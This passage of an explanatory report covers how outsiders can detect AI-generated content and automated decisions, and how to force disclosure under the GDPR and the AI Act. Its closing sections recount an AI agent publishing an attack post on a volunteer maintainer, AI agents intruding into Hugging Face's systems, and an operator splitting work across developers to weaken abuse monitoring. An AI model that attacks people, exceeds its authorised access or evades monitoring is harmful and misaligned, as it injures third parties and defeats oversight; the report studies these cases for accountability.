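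Nadia can't run this check herself. Anthropic offers watermark detection only in a private preview, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, journalists, independent researchers and EU civil society groups can apply for access. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) noted on 20 November that most people could not test a text. There is a case for restricting access, since anyone who can query a detector without restriction can keep editing a text until the mark disappears. But Nadia therefore needs a journalist or an organisation to take an interest in a single e-mail. They would also have to guess the model developer correctly. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. Those that watermark text each use their own keys, and there is no shared place to check them all.

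A negative result also would not show that the employer did not use AI. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers controls the step that adds the watermark and can leave it out.

### Pictures, recordings and signed files

Someone whose face appears in a fake picture has a better chance than Nadia of detecting AI use. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It checks images, video and audio for watermarks in the pixels or the sound, and those in images survive a screenshot. The detector recognises only the marks of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). If it finds no watermark, the picture may be real, another company's tool may have made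 it, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark.

The only accuracy figures come from Google DeepMind's own researchers. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports their results for a variant of the image watermark for outside companies. Under the worst alterations they tried, the watermark was still detectable in 99.72% of cases, compared with 83.37% for the next best method, and its false alarm rate was 0.1%. The public website may not perform as well.

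Signed provenance records work differently because they accompany the content. The usual standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that publishes it. A camera, editing program or AI image generator records where the file came from, what edits it has had and whether AI was involved. The tool cryptographically ties this record to the file and signs it with a certificate. Anyone with a suitable reader can check who signed the record and whether someone has tampered with it. Anthropic has a free checker for files that Claude produced, and OpenAI has attached such records to images since 2024.

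The signature is useful to an outsider because it can identify a company, but it proves less than people tend to assume. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications make only two security claims: a checker can detect tampering with the record, and it can detect changes to certain parts of the file. The second claim doesn't cover parts in an "exclusion range". A valid record also doesn't mean the picture is true, and a forger can paste the standard's icon onto an image that has no record, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns.

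More often, the record has been lost, because screenshots remove it and so do many social media sites when they re-encode an upload. By the time a victim finds a fake picture of herself, it has usually been screenshotted or re-uploaded several times. A watermark can help if it contains a pointer to the lost record. Neither method works if someone makes the picture at home with open-source software that adds no marks, a gap that *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes.

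### Detectors that judge the wording

Commercial text detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero need no watermark key or cooperation from the model developer, so they can also catch text from models that don't watermark their output. Pangram trains a classifier on human texts and closely matched AI texts so that it picks up differences in wording. The classifier then splits a new text into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-written, and combines these into a label such as "human", "mixed" or "AI". Simpler detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, on the assumption that machines write more predictably than people. This puts people with a limited vocabulary at a disadvantage, and earlier research cited by Nemecek and colleagues found that such detectors flagged non-native English writers more often.

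These tools had a poor reputation for years, and OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy. The best ones are now much better, at least on text that is wholly human or wholly AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent AI models, and neither made a mistake. (A tool with a true error rate of 1% could easily make no mistakes on 200 texts.) *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram on 20,100 older web pages assumed to be human-written, and it flagged two as AI-written. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%, so the choice of tool matters a great deal. Pangram caught 71% of AI-written text in languages other than English, and the open detector caught 36%.

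Detection is less accurate when people and software write together, as they often do in offices. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 articles that the detector Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human, and ran a second detector, GPTZero, on all of them. The two disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Nobody knew whether people or AI had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was wrong.

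*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms when it counted only the clear "AI" label. GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results were also counted. A letter that a recruiter drafted and a chatbot polished falls into this uncertain category. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concluded that rules letting reviewers of scientific papers polish their reviews with a language model cannot currently be enforced.

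Vendors advertise the favourable numbers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collected such claims, including GPTZero's 99.76% average accuracy with 0.08% false positives. Based on the independent tests, figures like these are believable for long, unedited English text, but they may not apply to Nadia's e-mail, which is short and may be a template.

### How many flagged letters are really AI-written?

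Even an accurate error rate can mislead, because the chance that a flagged text is AI-written also depends on how common AI-written text is. Suppose a group of job seekers collects 1,000 rejection letters, of which AI wrote 100. Their detector catches 90% of the AI letters and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 90 AI letters and 45 of the 900 human ones. Of the 135 flagged letters, 67% are AI-written, although most people would expect about 90%.

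If AI letters are rarer, the share falls, because there are more human letters to flag by mistake:

| AI letters per 1,000 | Caught | Human letters wrongly flagged | All flagged | AI share of flagged letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 475 | 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 220 | 82% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 135 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 67 | 27% |

If a share *p* of the letters is AI-written, and the detector catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the AI share of the flagged letters is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When AI letters are rare, the false-alarm rate *f* matters far more than *c*. At Pangram's rate on old web pages, about 1 in 10,000, almost every flag in the bottom row would be correct, while at the open detector's 8%, about four out of five would be wrong.

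Testing more letters raises the risk of a false alarm. If Nadia runs ten human-written letters through a detector that wrongly flags 5%, and the errors are independent, she has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Someone who keeps testing letters until one is flagged as AI will probably find one, even if people wrote them all.

### Clues to an automated decision

No tool can detect whether AI made a decision. Applicants have to rely on circumstantial signs, most of which suggest only that some kind of software was involved. If Nadia's rejection had arrived 30 seconds after she clicked "submit", that would have been good evidence that nobody read her CV, but a simple rule based on her answer to a yes-or-no question could have triggered it without AI. A slow reply doesn't rule AI out, as Nadia's two-day wait shows.

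An e-mail sent at three on a Sunday morning is weaker evidence. Software may have made the decision, but a recruiter may also have made it on Friday and the e-mail went out in an overnight batch, or the recruiter may work in another time zone. Identical wording is even weaker evidence. If Nadia and a friend get the same letter, the employer uses a template, as employers did long before AI. Letters that vary in wording and refer to details of each CV are a better reason to suspect a language model, but you still couldn't tell from them what made the decision.

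The most useful clue is the web address of the application page. The vendor runs Nadia's page, so the address may contain the vendor's name. That would prove that the vendor handles the applications, but not that it scores them, because many of these products mainly store and forward CVs, and an employer may leave scoring off or use another company's scoring tool. If the page is under the employer's own address, the vendor's name may not appear.

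If Nadia knows the vendor's name, however, she can read what it tells its customers. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, the credit-reporting case about a hiring platform, cites the company's data sheets and engineering blog to describe how its scoring works. Marketing material may exaggerate what a product can do, and it can't show what happened to one application, but it gives Nadia something specific to ask the employer about. She should save a copy of the page and its address before the vacancy closes and the page disappears.

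### What groups can find out

A single applicant has nothing to compare her rejection with, but a group can create a comparison through a paired test. Researchers send an employer applications that match in everything relevant to the job and differ in one feature, such as a name that suggests a particular ethnicity. The design's main strength, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains, is that a consistent difference in replies must come from that feature, because everything else is equal.

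Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) did this in the United States, sending 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements for new graduates. For management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men got 28% to 43% fewer callbacks than otherwise identical White men. That is strong evidence of discrimination, but a callback rate doesn't show whether a person or a program screened the applications. The researchers think discrimination grows where employers rely more on subjective judgment, which suggests that people are at least as likely a cause as software.

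An earlier test with more than 80,000 applications leaves the same doubt. In TechTarget's *White-sounding names have edge in hiring, bias study says*, the sociologist Donald Tomaskovic-Devey suggested that screening software might be reacting to names, but said the bigger problem may be managers who decide without supervision.

Mack Institute's *The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring*, a research proposal, describes an experiment that could tell whether software or people are screening applications. Researchers would send applications to thousands of jobs and hide the text of the job advertisement in half of the CVs, where software can read it but people can't. If the CVs with hidden text do better, software must be reading them. The result would show how common software screening is, though it couldn't distinguish a modern language model from a program that counts keywords.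 An applicant who tried this on her own would learn nothing from one reply, and might appear to be cheating if the employer noticed.

Comparison works outside hiring too. In September 2025 the testing organisation Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested whether the grocery delivery service Instacart showed different people different prices for the same goods. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes live tests with 437 volunteers in four American cities. In five controlled experiments, volunteers put the same products from the same store into their carts at the same time, took screenshots of the prices, and stopped before paying. Because they all shopped at once, ordinary price changes during the day couldn't explain a difference.

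Seventy-four percent of the items appeared at more than one price. ConsumerAffairs' *Study found Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers* reports two to five prices per item and basket totals that varied by 7% on average. At one Safeway near Seattle, the same basket cost some volunteers about $114 and others nearly $124, according to KRGV, a Texas television station. Every volunteer was part of a price experiment, but any of them shopping alone would have seen one ordinary-looking price per item.

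Instacart told CBS (2025) that ten retailers were running such tests in its app, but that the tests were not "dynamic pricing" and prices never changed in real time. The groups published their findings on 9 December, and on 22 December the company said it would end the programme (Fortune, 2025).

The audit proved that prices differed between shoppers, but the screenshots could not show that AI caused the differences, because a program that assigns prices at random would produce the same pattern. The link to AI came from public information about the company. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation of the audit, notes that in 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, a firm that makes AI software for testing prices. The test was also unusually easy to run, because testers could see prices immediately without inventing a personal history.

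The other way to make a comparison is for many people who applied to several employers to pool their results and check whether the same people are rejected everywhere more often than chance would predict. The pymetrics study used the vendor's own records for this. Its researchers said in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four. At the vendor's average rejection rate, four independent decisions would reject only about 3% everywhere. When the researchers applied the same method to an earlier test of 83,000 applications to large companies, the results closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

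This contrast suggests shared software but doesn't prove it. Invented applicants are more alike than real ones, and some real people may do badly with any employer. Job seekers who pool their own letters would have a skewed sample, because people who were rejected are more likely to join than people who got the job. They would also need to know which employers use the same vendor to look for the pattern.

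### What a positive result leaves open

Suppose a journalist with access to Anthropic's detector finds Claude's watermark in Nadia's e-mail. That would point to Anthropic as the model developer, because another company's text wouldn't match the key. It wouldn't identify the vendor, since many products use the same model and, according to Anthropic, the mark carries no information about the customer. The journalist also couldn't tell from the mark whether Claude wrote the e-mail or heavily edited a recruiter's draft.

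A watermark could also identify the customer behind a text, since some designs encode an account number and a developer could give each customer a separate key. That would help outsiders find the company behind a harmful text, but it would also let developers trace what ordinary users write. Many users feared this when Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can check how it assigns its keys.

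The page address might give Nadia the vendor's name, and the two clues together might identify two of the four companies. She still wouldn't know whether the score caused her rejection. The job might already have gone to someone else, or a recruiter might have read her CV and preferred another candidate. To find out, she needs the score, that day's cut-off and a log of who opened her file, and only the companies have those.

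## How can an outsider force disclosure?

Nadia can start with the employer, whose name she already has. Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask a controller whether it uses data about them. If it does, they can get a copy of the data and several facts about how the controller uses it. Nadia doesn't have to show that AI was involved, so the request suits someone who only suspects it was and has nothing but an e-mail to go on.

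### The first letter

Her letter should ask for everything the employer and its suppliers hold on her application: the score, the model's two-sentence explanation, any recruiter's notes, and the CV text as the software extracted it. The extracted text is easy to forget but may matter most. If the software dropped the line about her evening diploma, she would see the gap, and Article 16 would let her demand that the employer complete the record. She should also ask who received her data, the source of any data she didn't supply, and whether the employer made an automated decision and how it worked.

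The employer has one month to answer. It can take two more if the request is complex, but it must tell her about the delay and the reasons for it within the first month. It can't charge for the answer unless it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Employers often delete applications after some months, so she should write soon. If she needs the data for a legal claim, Article 18 lets her require the employer to keep them even after it no longer needs them.

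Nadia sends the letter to the employer, even though the vendor holds most of the records, because Article 15 binds controllers. A vendor that is only a processor has to help the employer answer but does not have to answer Nadia itself. If the vendor is also a controller because it uses CVs to improve its product, she can send it the same letter.

### Getting the names of the other companies

The employer's privacy notice may mention only "recruitment software providers", but Nadia is entitled to more detail if she asks for it. In January 2019 a man known as RW asked the Austrian postal company Österreichische Post who had received his data. It replied that it offered data to trading partners for marketing and referred him to a website. After he sued, it described the recipients by type, including mail-order firms, IT companies, charities and political parties. Two Austrian courts thought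 that was enough, because Article 15 refers to "recipients or categories of recipient". Austria's Supreme Court doubted this because it feared that almost no company would name recipients if it could choose to give only categories.

In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a controller must, on request, disclose the actual identity of the recipients of personal data. According to the court's press release, the controller may give categories of recipients instead only if it cannot yet identify them, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Nadia's employer knows who its vendor is, so it has to name the vendor.

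Nadia's right to the names of the cloud company and the model developer is less certain, because the case concerned business customers, not subprocessors. The GDPR defines a recipient as any body that receives personal data, "whether a third party or not", which is broad enough to include processors and their subprocessors. It would be a weak answer for the employer to say that it gave the CV only to the vendor, because the vendor passed the CV on while working for the employer. A 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, also says that controllers should have the names of all their processors and subprocessors readily available. No CJEU ruling settles the point, but the better reading is that Nadia can get all three names, and she should explicitly ask for subprocessors in her request.

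### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A recital gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the employer relies on a contract or consent, Nadia can still give her side, contest the result and demand that a person step in, which could mean a recruiter reading her CV.

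The weak point in the GDPR's rules on automated decisions is that they cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company can therefore argue that they don't apply because its software only advises and a person decides. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubt how much the GDPR's right to an explanation can achieve, partly because so many automated decisions remain outside these rules.

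In case C-634/21, the credit agency SCHUFA similarly argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had decided about the loan. As EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains, the CJEU rejected this argument for cases in which the bank draws strongly on the score. Otherwise the customer couldn't have forced either company to explain the score, because the bank hadn't calculated it and so couldn't explain it, and the agency would have had no duty to.

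SCHUFA ran its scoring as its own business, so the customer could question it directly. Nadia could do the same with a vendor that keeps one profile of her for many employers and decides for itself how to use it. If the vendor works only on the employer's instructions, its scoring counts as the employer's, and her questions still go to the employer.

### What must the company explain?

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that SCHUFA left open how much a controller has to explain. The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. It told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting",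 and otherwise relied on trade secrecy.

The CJEU held that the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because few people could make sense of either. The court suggested that a controller might explain how much different data would have changed the result.

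Nadia would learn from a good answer that the software compared her CV with the employer's criteria, that her score of 54 fell short of the cut-off of 60, and that she would have scored, say, 63 with the diploma on record. The vendor could get the last number by running the corrected CV through the same software. If the software used a language model, the vendor would have to run both versions of the CV several times, and it couldn't do the test at all once the developer had retired that model. The employer might then offer the model's own two-sentence explanation, which would be a poor substitute.

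The employer also cannot refuse disclosure simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure that protects the secret during independent review. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The datenschutz notizen article *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that such a rule conflicts with EU law because it fixes the outcome in advance, while the GDPR requires weighing each case.

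CK's experience is less encouraging than the ruling. She won a final judgment in October 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, refused, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. She had to sue again. The second court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that CK could check the explanation. The CJEU did not require that much disclosure. It ruled more than five years after the first judgment, and only told the Austrian court how to proceed.

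Two pending matters could change these rights. In October 2025, a court in Varna, Bulgaria, asked the CJEU about a company's alleged failure to give a person full copies of material containing their data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice announced preliminary reference proceedings involving Viva Credit AD*. The answer could decide whether someone like Nadia gets the documents or only the data taken from them. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would let controllers refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Employers would probably try that argument on applicants who want evidence for a lawsuit.

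### What happens when people ask?

Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, summarise three studies in which researchers sent real requests. The most relevant is by Wulf and Seizov, who in 2024 reported on requests about automated decisions to 100 companies in Germany, from airlines to insurers. Half of the replies took 12 days or less, though the slowest took 112. The quality was much worse than the speed:

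| What the companies did | Share |
|---|---|
| Only pointed to the privacy policy | 32% |
| Wrote a personalised reply | 46% |
| Enclosed no personal data | 65% |
| Enclosed data that AI had processed | 24% |
| Gave an opaque or incomplete account of their AI use | 51% |
| Gave a sufficiently specific and clear account | 18% |

One disclosure was more than 19,000 words long. About a quarter of the companies reported making automated decisions, but Wulf and Seizov suspected that some had given false answers or not disclosed their AI. Hospes and colleagues give no separate figure for companies that never replied.

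Older studies found similar results. Between 2012 and 2015, the IRISS project examined 184 requests in ten European countries. In 71% of cases, the organisation gave no information on automated decisions or fell short of what the law required, and the researchers had to take 21% of cases to a data protection authority. In Austria, Rothmann sent 29 requests to operators of surveillance cameras in 2013 and 2014, and only three gave everything the law required. Some operators cited an interpretation of the law that would have required him to get a certificate of good conduct first.

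IRISS and Rothmann did their research before the GDPR applied, and all three studies predate the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling, so companies may answer better now. But Wulf and Seizov asked ordinary businesses about their use of AI in general, and an employer that has just rejected someone has more reason to be careful about what it discloses. Nadia can probably expect a reply within the month, but she will probably have to write a second letter.

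### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make on the advice of software, which the GDPR handles badly. It applies when a deployer bases a decision about someone on output from a high-risk Annex III system, such as hiring software, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If that person asks, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, excludes systems for critical infrastructure and allows EU or national law to make further exceptions.

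A recital says the decision should rest "mainly" on the AI system's output, but the article itself doesn't. Hospes and colleagues conclude that any output with real influence on the result is enough for the right to an explanation to apply. On that reading, Nadia could ask for an explanation even if a recruiter had read her CV with her score of 54 beside it. The employer would have to say at what stage it used the software, how much freedom the recruiter had to depart from the score, and whether the recruiter used that freedom, so it could not rely on "human review" without describing the review.

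The "main elements" are vaguer. An earlier draft from the European Parliament required the deployer to disclose the main parameters and the related input data, but the final text mentions neither. Hospes and colleagues argue that an explanation without the input data would defeat its purpose, and that it should also show how much weight each factor had. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker doubts that the article generally covers such weights. The article also sets no deadline, so Hospes and colleagues suggest borrowing the GDPR's one month. They think companies might also be able to use Article 86, such as a small firm refused a bank loan, because the text says "person" without limiting it to natural persons.

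The article applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. Nadia could therefore go back and forth between two laws, with the employer saying each time that the one she cites doesn't apply. The Research Institute's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for consumers, advises people to invoke both rights in the same letter.

### Does Article 86 help anyone yet?

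Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113, which sets that date as the general start and delays only certain parts. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the delayed rules for high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. A law firm's alert, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also says that everything the amendment did not delay applies from August.

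In practice, Nadia cannot use this right before 2 December 2027. It applies only to a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6(2), which makes hiring software high-risk, is among the delayed rules. Annex III already lists hiring software, but even if that were enough to make it high-risk, Article 111 exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the delayed rules begin. Software that rejects an applicant in 2026 is already on the market, so no update before December 2027 can bring it under the act. No court has confirmed this reading, but it is hard to argue against.

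Some vendors could avoid the duty for years after 2027. According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption applies to the type and model. Once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same product to new employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

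A district court in Sofia has nevertheless tried to get early answers from the CJEU. In the CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), it asked whether Article 86 lets a phone customer learn how software generated her bills. The CJEU's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the CJEU dismissed a second request in the same dispute in December 2025 because the request contained too little information. In the pending DZI case, which concerns an expert's use of software in a dispute between insurers, the Sofia court asks directly whether the CJEU can interpret rules that don't apply yet.

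### Should the operator be the only one who has to explain?

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, says official guidelines on Article 86 of the AI Act should tell operators to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Under its proposals, operators who think they owe no explanation should say why within a short fixed time. Explanations should also let people see whether the company broke the Act, for example by using the system without real human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. BEUC fears that without such guidelines the right to an explanation could become "a purely formal obligation".

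The demand that refusals include reasons is the most practical of these, because it would give Nadia something to show a regulator. BEUC wants explanations to be automatic, but the text gives only a right "to obtain" one. Guidelines can therefore encourage companies to volunteer explanations, but probably can't require them to.

Article 86 places the whole duty to explain on the operator, and there is a good case for that. Nadia knows the employer, which chose the software and set the cut-off. A letter from a model developer that knew nothing about her job would be of little use to her. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes how Article 13 is supposed to fill the gaps in the operator's knowledge, by having the provider give it information about the system that it can use in its explanation. Placing the duty on one company also stops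 the companies from sending her to each other.

Article 13 documentation describes how a system works in general, but Nadia wants to know about one score. The employer can't see the vendor's standing instructions and may not be able to rerun the model. Making the employer solely responsible therefore works only if regulators refuse to accept "our vendor won't tell us" as an answer. Employers would then have a reason to write contracts that require vendors to provide the records.

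The arrangement also works poorly when one company sells a score and another makes the decision. Hospes and colleagues think the person could "probably" claim against a credit agency, since the agency uses the AI system. She would first have to send the phone company a request under Article 15 to find out which agency it was.

### Registers and freedom-of-information requests

A public register could replace some of these letters. The AI Act creates an EU database in which providers must register Annex III systems, and the Research Institute's manual suggests searching it to see whether a system counts as high-risk. But the database lists products, and only public authorities have to register that they use one. Nadia could look up a vendor whose name she had found in a web address, but she couldn't find the vendor by searching for her employer.

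Vendors that consider their Annex III system exempt from the high-risk rules must register it too. The 2026 amendment removed the summary of the vendor's grounds and the list of countries where it sells the system from those entries. An outsider can still see which of the act's exemption conditions the vendor relies on, but not why it thinks its system meets them. This matters less for hiring, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

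Some governments, including those of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, publish registers of algorithms used in the public sector. A benefit claimant who knows only which office rejected him can use a register to look for that office's software. How well this works depends on whether each office enters its systems and updates the entries.

If the register lacks the information, a freedom-of-information request may help. These requests apply only to public bodies, so a logistics company would not have to answer one. If Nadia had applied to a city's transport department, she could have asked for the software contract, the vendor's name, the instructions to staff and any test for bias. She would not have had to show that the decision affected her, and neither would a journalist or a union. She also would not have needed to know the vendor's name, because she could have asked for "any contract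 for software used to rank applicants".

A request usually produces documents rather than explanations, though this depends on the wording of the law. India's Right to Information Act defines information somewhat more broadly, to include "decision-making processes", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Elsewhere, the office may have no document that explains the score, and it may black out parts of the contract as the vendor's trade secrets. A general answer about the system also won't include an applicant's own result. To get that, she would add a request under Article 15, which also binds public bodies.

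### What a court can order

A lawsuit can force companies to hand over documents they would never release voluntarily. In the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena companies that aren't part of the case. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge ordered Workday, another hiring vendor, to provide a list of customers. But the plaintiff has to file first, with enough facts to keep the judge from dismissing the claim, and an applicant may not have those facts. The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 15, so many applicants have little information at that stage, except in states such as Colorado, whose new rules provide for disclosures on request.

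English courts can order a likely defendant to produce documents before anyone has filed a claim. They can also order a company that was involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. Lawyers call this second kind of order a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1974 patent case. It is one of the few tools made for people who don't know whom to sue, but the applicant must know of someone who can identify the wrongdoer and must pay a lawyer to apply.

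Courts in much of continental Europe order less disclosure. A claimant usually has to specify the document she wants, which is hard if she has never seen the system. The EU's new Product Liability Directive eases this requirement for claims about defective products.

Under EU equality law, a court can treat an employer's complete refusal to give information as one sign of discrimination, even though a rejected applicant has no right under that law to know who was hired. The CJEU held this in 2012 in the case of Galina Meister, a software developer who wanted to know whom a German company had hired after it rejected her twice without an interview. Nadia should therefore ask precise questions and keep the replies, including the evasive ones.

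### Knowing whom to ask

Most of these routes assume some of the knowledge that the outsider is trying to get:

| Route | Who answers | What she must know first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller | The controller's name | Explains the logic only for automated decisions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Operator | The operator's name | No practical effect before December 2027 |
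| EU database | Anyone can search it | A vendor or product | Doesn't list private operators |
| Freedom of information | Public body | Which body is responsible | Public sector only |
| Court order | Defendant, sometimes another company | Someone to sue, or someone who knows the wrongdoer | Cost, and facts to support a claim |

Nadia can get around the problem because she knows one company in the chain. The employer has to name the vendor, and its answer should also name the cloud company and the model developer. But if the employer gives a false answer, she may not notice. If it writes "we do not use automated decision-making", she has no recipient to question or logic to challenge, and she would need a regulator to look at the employer's records.

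The passenger whose trip was cancelled by someone else's booking agent is in a harder position, but he can at least write to the airline. Article 15 would require it to give him the data it holds on his booking, which may include the time of the cancellation and the account that made it. The firm that receives millions of automated queries can't use Article 15, because it is a company. It has to work out who runs the agent from a traffic log with network addresses and perhaps an account name.

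## How can an AI agent be traced to its operator?

The firm with the traffic log needs to find the agent's operator, who can switch the agent off and is the obvious first party to claim damages from. The log probably contains some of the information needed to identify the operator, but the rest is in other companies' records, which those companies don't have to show to a stranger. In each of three incidents from 2026, the operator became known by contacting the victim, and nobody found it by following records from one company to the next.

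### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code, and Shambaugh turned it down. The account, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him by name.

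Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI agent. The code was clearly AI-generated, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted, and the profile had crab, shrimp and lobster emoji associated with OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints Shambaugh's posts about the affair, including his later analysis of the account's activity. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. Nobody works like that without sleep, though a person could still have sent the agent instructions during those hours.

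None of this pointed to an owner. Shambaugh asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He asked anyone who claimed it to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controls the account can pass this test, and that person can stay anonymous.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to the AI Incident Database, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" and said it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. His estimates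 depend partly on the operator's word, which he can't verify because the only activity log he has is GitHub's. The person who came forward is probably the real operator, since they posted on the agent's blog, but the AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown.

The operator also switched between models from several developers, so that no one company saw everything the agent did. Suppose one company's model read the comments on GitHub, a second company's model wrote the post, and a third's uploaded it. The first company would see a discussion about code, and the third would see an ordinary upload. Only the second would see an attack on a named person, perhaps without learning that it had been published. Each company's automatic abuse checks would therefore have less information to work with.

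This makes monitoring harder, but it matters less for tracing. Agent software usually sends its standing instructions and recent history with each request, so the second developer would probably have the whole post, the agent's instructions and the account that paid for the requests. One such account could be enough to identify the operator. Shambaugh would have had difficulty knowing which developer to ask, because the post doesn't show which model wrote it.

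### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had better evidence and a security team to study it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion that the company's own monitoring had detected earlier that week. The company concluded that AI agents were responsible because it had logged more than 17,000 events across many short-lived computing environments. It didn't know which model the agents used, and it reported the intrusion to the police.

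The analysis nearly failed because Hugging Face first gave the log to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked it. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own servers, which a smaller victim might not have been able to do.

OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an internal alert flagged strange activity in a test of its models' hacking skills, but OpenAI did not at first connect this to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while cleaning up after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server,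 and an account at a third company that OpenAI had found in its own search. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably involved, and announced it publicly on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that this was five days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party.

So the victim had two clues to the operator's identity, a server name and an account, before the operator knew it was involved. But only someone who recognised the server name could use it, and the account belonged to somebody else. The match came quickly because both companies had kept detailed logs and were willing to compare them. OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

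### The false tip in Philadelphia

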